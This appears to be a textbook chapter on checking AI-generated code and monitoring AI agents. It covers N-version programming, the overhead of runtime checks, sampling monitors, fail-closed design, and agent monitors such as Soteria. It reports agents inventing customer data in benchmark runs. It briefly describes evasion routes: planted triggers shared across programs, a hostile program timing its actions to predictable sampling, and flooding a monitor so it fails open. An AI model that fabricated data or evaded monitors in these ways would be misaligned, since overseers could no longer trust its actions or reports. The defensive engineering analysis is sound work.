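### Programs that check each other

If nobody can verify a generated program, an operator might have a second one written to the same specification and compare their results. If the results differ, at least one program is wrong. With three or more versions, the operator can take a majority vote, a technique called N-version programming. It works best if the versions fail independently, because two programs that each fail on one input in 1,000 would then fail together on one in a million.

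Independence does not follow from keeping the developers apart, because some inputs are harder than others. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written version fails on input x. The probability that two versions both fail on a random input is the average of θ(x)², which equals

(average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The first term is the rate at which two versions would fail together if their failures were independent, and the second is positive whenever some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that one input in 1,000 is hard, and that each version has an even chance of failing on a hard input and never fails on the others. Each version then fails on one input in 2,000. If the failures were independent, both versions would fail together on one input in 4 million, but they actually do so on one in 4,000.

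In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities write the same missile-defence program separately, and the programs failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. They combined five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the 200 entry tests. On a million random inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Programs written by different agents and in different languages failed together, and many of the failures came from hard or ambiguous parts of the specification.

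Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three. Of the 17,296 possible groups, 11,844 never failed, so the other 5,452 must have averaged about 416 failures each. Wrong answers can win a vote only when at least two members of a group fail on the same input. Two or more programs failed together on only 429 inputs, so these groups failed, on average, on nearly all of them. This suggests that many of the programs had the same fault.

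Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, used twelve models and 224 contest problems with precise specifications, so ambiguity is a less likely explanation for shared failures. Voting among three programs delivered 0.43 of the improvement expected if programs failed independently, and voting among five delivered 0.44. With five programs, the share of problems solved completely rose from 0.88 to 0.91, whereas independent failures would have given roughly 0.95.

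Groups written by a single model achieved less than 0.3. Their problems were no harder, which suggests that the model and its training are one source of shared errors. Mixing models helped much more than changing the programming language or the prompt. It does not eliminate shared errors, because different companies train on overlapping text and some models are derived from others. When the researchers read the code, they also found that different failures often had the same underlying fault.

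An operator who wants two programs to check each other should first settle any ambiguous points in the specification, then have models from different developers write the programs. It may also help to give the second program a different task. For example, if the first program shrinks a photograph to a thumbnail, the second could measure the finished thumbnail, because it then cannot repeat a mistake in the shrinking code.

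These measurements cover only accidental errors. A compromised provider could plant the same trigger in both programs, which would then agree on the harmful action whenever the trigger appeared.

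## What monitoring costs and what assurance it buys

The photo website could run all three checks, isolate each one and prove parts of the code correct. Each measure takes time, and some also stop harmless work. A simple model of the running time shows which checks are worth removing, moving or keeping.

### A cost model for checks

Suppose that check i runs nᵢ times during a job and takes cᵢ seconds each time. Let B be the time lost because the checks prevent the compiler from optimising the surrounding code. The added time is

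n₁c₁ + n₂c₂ + … + B,

and the overhead is this sum divided by the time the job takes without checks.

So far, the thumbnail function has copied the pixel at every twentieth column and row. A version that makes smoother thumbnails might average 200 of the 400 photograph pixels that each thumbnail pixel represents, for a total of 3,000,000 reads. Assume that this job takes 20 milliseconds without checks, that B is zero, and that the checks take the times below.

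| Check | Runs per thumbnail | Time per run | Added time | Overhead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, on each pixel read | 3,000,000 | 1 nanosecond | 3 ms | 15% |
| B, on the finished thumbnail | 1 | 1 microsecond | 0.001 ms | 0.005% |
| C, on the file write, in a mediator | 1 | 50 microseconds | 0.05 ms | 0.25% |

The total is 3.051 milliseconds, an overhead of about 15.3 percent. If a prover shows that two thirds of the pixel checks are dead, the total falls to 1.051 milliseconds, or about 5.3 percent. If a single test before the loop can replace all the pixel checks, the overhead falls to about 0.3 percent.

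Check C takes as long as 50,000 pixel checks, but it runs only once, so it adds a sixtieth as much time as check A. In a program that saves 10,000 small files, however, check C would take half a second in total.

Proving checks dead also takes time. If the proofs take five minutes and save 2 milliseconds per thumbnail, the website has to make 150,000 thumbnails to recover the time spent on them. If it regenerates its code before making that many, it would do better to keep the checks or use a guard that is quick to find.

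B is the hardest part to predict. If the pixel checks stop the compiler from processing several pixels at once, the job might take 30 milliseconds instead of 20, and the total overhead would be 65 percent. In ODeSSy's benchmarks, zlib and Julia's matrix multiplication were at opposite extremes, and B was negative for programs that ran slower with fewer checks. An engineer therefore has to time the whole program with and without its checks.

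### Bounds checks in production

The largest published deployment of bounds checks had a much lower overhead than the example, averaging 0.30 percent across Google's production services. *Retrofitting spatial safety to hundreds of millions of lines of C++* (2024) describes how the company switched on a hardened version of libc++, LLVM's C++ standard library, across the servers that run services such as Search, Gmail and YouTube. The hardened library compares each index with the length of the container before accessing an element.

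The overhead is low partly because the compiler removes redundant checks. Google also used profile-guided optimisation, in which the compiler uses records of earlier runs to decide which code to make fast. Removing one unnecessary check from the library reduced the overhead from 0.35 to 0.30 percent. The average leaves out some of the cases with the highest overhead. A few speed-critical pieces of code still use unchecked accesses, which engineers review individually, and a small number of components have opted out. A program that spends all its time in one pixel loop could easily have a higher overhead than a mail server.

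The checks exposed more than 1,000 bugs, and the rate of segmentation faults (crashes from invalid memory accesses) fell by 30 percent. The checks also disrupted an attack by Google's own security testers. Google expects them to prevent 1,000 to 2,000 new bugs a year.

The hardened library protects only accesses that go through its own containers. If a generator writes `photo[i]` with a plain C pointer, as in the examples so far, the library does not check the index. The library also does not stop a program from using memory after releasing it. To get check A from the library, the website would have to make the build reject code that uses plain pointers instead of checked containers. Google is moving its code towards such a rule.

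Other C++ users can now get similar protection. *Practical Security in Production* (Dionne, Shavrick and Varlamov, 2025) describes the version of the library that Google uses as the result of joint work with Apple. According to Sutter, C++26 includes a hardened standard library that covers dozens of common operations. But operators cannot assume that the checks are on. LLVM's *Hardening Modes* lists four settings for libc++ (*none*, *fast*, *extensive* and *debug*), and the default is *none* unless the library's supplier has chosen another.

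Rust checks array indexes by default. Removing dead checks from the Rust compressor in ODeSSy's benchmarks sped it up on one machine and slowed it down on another, so no single figure describes how these checks affect speed.

### Sanitizers and isolation

AddressSanitizer, a widely used sanitizer, puts forbidden zones around each object in memory and checks every access against a record of permitted bytes. Its developers, Serebryany, Bruening and colleagues, measured an average slowdown of 73 percent on a standard set of processor benchmarks in 2012. Despite this slowdown, attackers can get past it. Song and colleagues explain that it misses an access that jumps over the forbidden zone and lands in another valid object. An attacker who controls the index can arrange such an access. Tools that record the limits of each pointer catch these accesses but slow the program further. Sanitizers therefore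 suit tests of generated code before release, where a slow run does little harm.

Software fault isolation adds less time because it checks only whether an access stays in the program's region. In 2010, Sehr, Muth and colleagues measured an average overhead of 7 percent for Native Client on 64-bit x86 processors and under 5 percent on ARM processors, again with standard benchmarks. The program still needs check A inside the region.

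WebAssembly provides a similar boundary with a larger measured slowdown. Jangda, Powers and colleagues found in 2019 that benchmark programs compiled to WebAssembly ran on average 45 percent slower in Firefox and 55 percent slower in Chrome than as ordinary machine code. These figures reflect all the differences in the code that browsers generated, not just the memory checks, and compilers have changed since then. At 55 percent slower, the 20-millisecond thumbnail job would take 31 milliseconds.

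The overhead of a user-space kernel depends on how often the program makes system calls. Young, Zhu and colleagues compared gVisor with ordinary containers in 2019. Simple system calls took at least 2.2 times as long in gVisor, and opening a file took 216 times as long. gVisor's developers have since reworked its file handling, so current figures may be much lower. Even the old figure would be tolerable for the thumbnail function. If an ordinary open takes 2 microseconds and the function opens two files, gVisor adds less than a millisecond. A program that opens thousands of files would slow down badly.

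Most of the delay a microVM adds comes at startup. Agache, Brooker and colleagues reported in 2020 that Firecracker starts a virtual machine in about 125 milliseconds and adds less than 5 megabytes of memory per machine. Starting a new machine for every thumbnail would take six times as long as the job itself. If the website uses one machine for 1,000 thumbnails, startup adds only 0.6 percent to the time for each job, but a photograph that corrupts the program could then affect the next customer's thumbnail. The operator can give each thumbnail a new machine without the wait by keeping a supply of machines already started, but this uses more memory.

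These percentages come from different programs, machines and years, so they can't be used to rank the mechanisms. They do show that overhead grows with memory accesses for sanitizers and fault isolation, with system calls for gVisor, and with new virtual machines for Firecracker.

Fewer overhead figures have been published for monitors of AI agents. Dantas and colleagues compared six such systems and found a published time per check, in milliseconds, for only one. None of the studies in their review measured how much monitoring slowed a whole task.

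### Checking only a sample

An operator can reduce overhead by checking a random sample of actions. Suppose that one action in 1,000 breaks the rule and the monitor checks 1 percent of all actions. The chance that a given action both breaks the rule and is in the sample is 1 in 100,000. Over 100,000 actions, the chance of at least one detection is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰˒⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63 percent.

Sampling therefore has a fair chance of revealing that the program breaks the rule, but it does not enforce the rule, because the first violation goes unchecked 99 percent of the time. On average, 99 violations take effect before the monitor detects one, which for check C could mean 99 overwritten files.

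Sampling works better for check B because the website can remake a bad thumbnail. If 1,000 randomly chosen thumbnails all have the right size, the website can also be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 0.3 percent of its thumbnails are the wrong size. This holds only while the photographs and the program stay the same, so the website has to restart the count when the generator rewrites the function.

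The sample must also be unpredictable. If the monitor checks every hundredth action, a hostile program can count its actions and behave well only on the ones that will be checked.

### The cost of a wrong alarm

A monitor that stops harmless actions can take more of people's time than computing time. At the rate measured for Tether, about 465 of every 10,000 harmless runs would raise an alarm. If a person needs five minutes to handle each alarm, that is about 39 hours of work.

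The harm from a false alarm depends on the response to it. Song and colleagues observe that protections in released software must not raise false alarms because each one terminates the program, whereas a tester can review and dismiss a sanitizer's report. Developers also often want a released program to survive harmless errors, such as a write to unused bytes between two variables. A bounds check that correctly detects such an error may therefore cause an outage that the error alone would not have caused.

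Google reduced this risk by introducing the hardened library in stages. Engineers first switched it on in tests, where it revealed hundreds of bugs, then left it running in pre-production systems, and then extended it to production over several months. Each new version of generated code could go through a shorter form of this process, using traffic recorded from the old version as test input.

An early warning also tends to be less certain. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that estimates the probability that a run will stay safe. It learns from earlier runs how often the system moves from one state to another, such as from "stove on, robot in the kitchen" to "stove on, robot elsewhere", and intervenes when its estimate falls below a threshold θ. In a driving simulator, the warning for one collision came 0.34 seconds ahead with θ = 0.3 and 23.87 seconds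 ahead with θ = 0.7. On a set of safe drives, however, the false-alarm rate was 0 percent with θ = 0.3, 75 percent with θ = 0.5, and 100 percent with θ = 0.7, which made the strictest setting useless as an alarm. The set covered only six kinds of situation, so the exact rates mean little.

In the same system, calculating the probability took 430 milliseconds per decision for a household robot. Because the model has a fixed number of states, the monitor can calculate the probability for each state in advance and look it up during the run, which took less than 50 milliseconds.

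### Halting, refusing and trying again

The fastest response to a violation is to stop the program. Hardened libc++ does this with a trap, an instruction that ends the program immediately. *Hardening in libc++*, the proposal for this design, describes the goal as turning undefined behaviour into guaranteed termination as quickly as possible. Once an index is out of range, the rest of the program's memory may be unreliable, which is a good reason not to let the program continue.

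Some C++ developers want to be able to log a violation and continue, which is called the *observe* semantics. On a C++ committee mailing list, Honermann (2025) wrote that he found *observe* useful and saw no reason to forbid it, though he would be very unhappy if it became the default. Ville Voutilainen replied that some hardened libraries exist to guarantee that a bad call never leads to undefined behaviour. For generated code, *observe* is reasonable during a trial on test data. In production, a program that fails check A would log the violation and then make the bad access anyway.

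Refusing a single action preserves more of the work than ending the task, but the program may then try something else. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues compared the two responses for a household agent that uses the language model GPT-4o-mini. The monitor either ended the task or sent the model a warning about the risk and a prompt to reconsider.

| Response | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
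|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| end the task | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| end the task | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| end the task | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| end the task | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| ask the model to reconsider | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Asking the model to reconsider saved most of the completed tasks but left more than five times as many unsafe runs as ending the task at the same threshold. The better response depends on how serious the harm is. A website's operator might accept asking the model to reconsider when the risk is a badly cropped photograph, but would want the task ended when the risk is a deleted archive.

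### Handing over to a simpler program

In the 1990s, Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed Simplex, a design that keeps a system working after a violation. A complex controller normally runs the system. A trusted switch transfers control to a much simpler controller, which engineers have verified, when the complex one is about to take the system outside the region from which the simpler one can still recover.

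The switch must detect danger early enough for the simple controller to prevent harm. Suppose a generated program drives a car at 20 metres per second and the simple controller can only brake, at 5 metres per second squared. The car needs 20²/(2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop. If the switch decides every 0.1 seconds, the car travels another 2 metres between decisions. The switch must hand over control while the obstacle is at least 42 metres away, and earlier still if the generated program could speed up between decisions.

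The trusted computing base includes the switch, the simple controller, the sensors and the model of the brakes. The design is attractive for generated code because the generated program is outside that base, so it can be as complex as its developers like and can change every day.

The website could use the original thumbnail function, which copies one pixel in 400, as its simple program. Engineers could verify this function once and run it whenever check B rejects the generated version's output. The customer would get a coarser thumbnail instead of an error. If check B rejects 1 percent of thumbnails and the simple function takes 5 milliseconds, the fallback adds 0.05 milliseconds per job on average.

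The design requires a simple action that is always safe. A car can brake and a website can show a plain thumbnail, but no verified program can finish an arbitrary office task for an AI agent. The nearest equivalent is to stop and ask a person.

### When the monitor does not answer

When a monitor crashes or takes too long, it fails open if the program proceeds without an answer, and fails closed if the program has to wait or give up.

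Failing open is dangerous if the program can influence how long the monitor takes, because a hostile program could flood the monitor with requests and send the forbidden one while the monitor is busy. The website should therefore fail closed on check C, although this reduces availability. If the mediator is down for 0.1 percent of the time, the website cannot save thumbnails during that time unless it queues them and saves them later. A timeout on check B can do less harm, because the website can go on showing the old thumbnail until the check has finished.

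An experiment with AI agents suggests that failing closed may reduce task success only slightly. *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model reviewed each action that an agent proposed. After three rejections in a row, the system accepted the last proposal anyway so that the task could continue. This happened in 28 of 1,980 runs, and only one of the 28 succeeded. Recalculating the results as if these runs had stopped changed the success rate by 0.3 percentage points in one configuration and not at all in the others.

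### The "verifier tax" on completed tasks

Sah and colleagues ran that experiment mainly to find out how blocking single actions with a monitor affects whole tasks. They used a benchmark in which an agent changes airline bookings or retail orders for a simulated customer and has to follow written rules, such as verifying the customer's identity first. They counted a task as complete if the database ended in the right state, and as safely complete if the agent also broke no rules. The table compares agents without a verifier with agents whose verifier received the rules.

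| Model and domain | Completed, without → with | Safely completed, without → with | Text processed, relative to no verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% → 23.3% | 0.0% → 0.0% | 2.8 times |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% → 21.5% | 0.0% → 0.6% | 2.6 times |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% → 25.3% | 0.7% → 4.7% | 2.2 times |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% → 5.5% | 2.6% → 2.9% | 2.0 times |

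In the table, the share of tasks completed safely was close to zero without a verifier and stayed the same or rose slightly with one. The table therefore does not support the survey by Dantas and colleagues, which lists the finding as enforcement reducing that share. Overall completion changed by at most 3.4 percentage points, which is within the variation between repeated runs. The verifier clearly added computation, because the models processed two to almost three times as much text.

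The verifier intercepted up to 94 percent of forbidden actions, but few tasks ended safely, mainly because the agents made up data. In one retail run without a verifier, a customer declined to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, found an account and continued. With GPT-OSS-20B, 93.7 percent of retail runs contained such invented data. A verifier that reads the proposed action as text can hardly tell a real customer number from an invented one. Sah and colleagues propose a check in ordinary code that accepts an identifier only if it appeared in an earlier result, but they have not tested it.

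The evidence is thin because both models are small and the same model proposed and judged the actions. Nobody has replicated the finding, so Dantas and colleagues give it their lowest grade of certainty.

In experiments with stronger models, all the monitors tested lowered completion rates on retail tasks, but only some did on airline tasks. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) tested three existing monitors on later versions of the same two domains. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 53.5 percent of the retail tasks without a monitor and between 35.1 and 44.7 percent with one. In the airline domain, it completed 64 percent without a monitor and between 56 and 70 percent with one.

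Part of the loss seems to come from blocking an action without offering an alternative. Soteria, the researchers' own system, has the agent write a plan as a graph of steps and conditions before it acts. A program verifier checks that every path through the graph obeys the rules. For example, it rejects a plan that cancels a booking without first checking whether the customer has already flown. During the run, a monitor checks each call against the rules. If it blocks a call, the agent receives the remaining steps of the verified plan.

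With Soteria, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 90.4 percent of the retail tasks and 88 percent of the airline tasks, with no violations. Across the four models tested, the cost per task in these two domains was 1.7 to 6.7 times that of an unmonitored agent, because the agent writes a new plan at each turn of the conversation. In a third set of tasks, which needed only one plan each, Soteria was cheaper than the unmonitored agent, but Claude Opus 4.6 completed only 18.6 percent of them. Without Soteria, it completed 30.2 percent of them, but only 11.6 percent without violations.

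The absence of violations is weaker evidence than it appears, because He and colleagues counted violations using the same rules the monitor enforces, and they corrected and extended those rules while auditing the results. The gain in completed tasks is more informative. In a separate comparison on the airline tasks, adding the monitor to an agent that already had a verified plan raised GPT-5.4-mini's completion from 54 to 60 percent and left Gemini 3 Flash's at 62 percent. Blocking therefore need not reduce completion if the agent has a permitted way to continue.

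### Where to spend an overhead budget

Suppose the website accepts 10 percent more running time for generated code. The following order puts the cheap protections against serious harm first.

1. **Check every irreversible effect before it happens.** For the thumbnail function this means check C on every file write, with no sampling, and a refusal if the mediator does not answer. It uses 0.25 percent of running time.
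2. **Protect the monitor from the program.** A check whose state the program can overwrite gives little assurance at any price. The operator should choose the boundary that the program crosses least often, such as a microVM for a long job with few files.
3. **Switch on the hardening that the language already offers.** The cost is usually small, but the default may be off, and the code has to use the checked containers.
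4. **Time the whole program and look for the check that dominates.** In the example this is check A, at 15 percent, which exceeds the budget on its own. Proving two thirds of its runs dead brings the total to 5.3 percent, and a guard in front of the loop does even better. If neither works, the website should accept a slower function, or put it in a WebAssembly or fault-isolation region, before it removes check A without a proof.
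5. **Delay or sample the checks on results that can be replaced.** Check B is too cheap to need this, but a language model that judges whether a thumbnail resembles the photograph could look at one in 100.
6. **Choose the response to each failure and measure finished work.** A count of blocked actions does not show whether customers get their thumbnails. Dantas and colleagues suggest a rule for choosing between monitors: discard those that are too slow or that cannot express enough of the required rules, then take the one with the highest share of tasks completed both correctly and safely.
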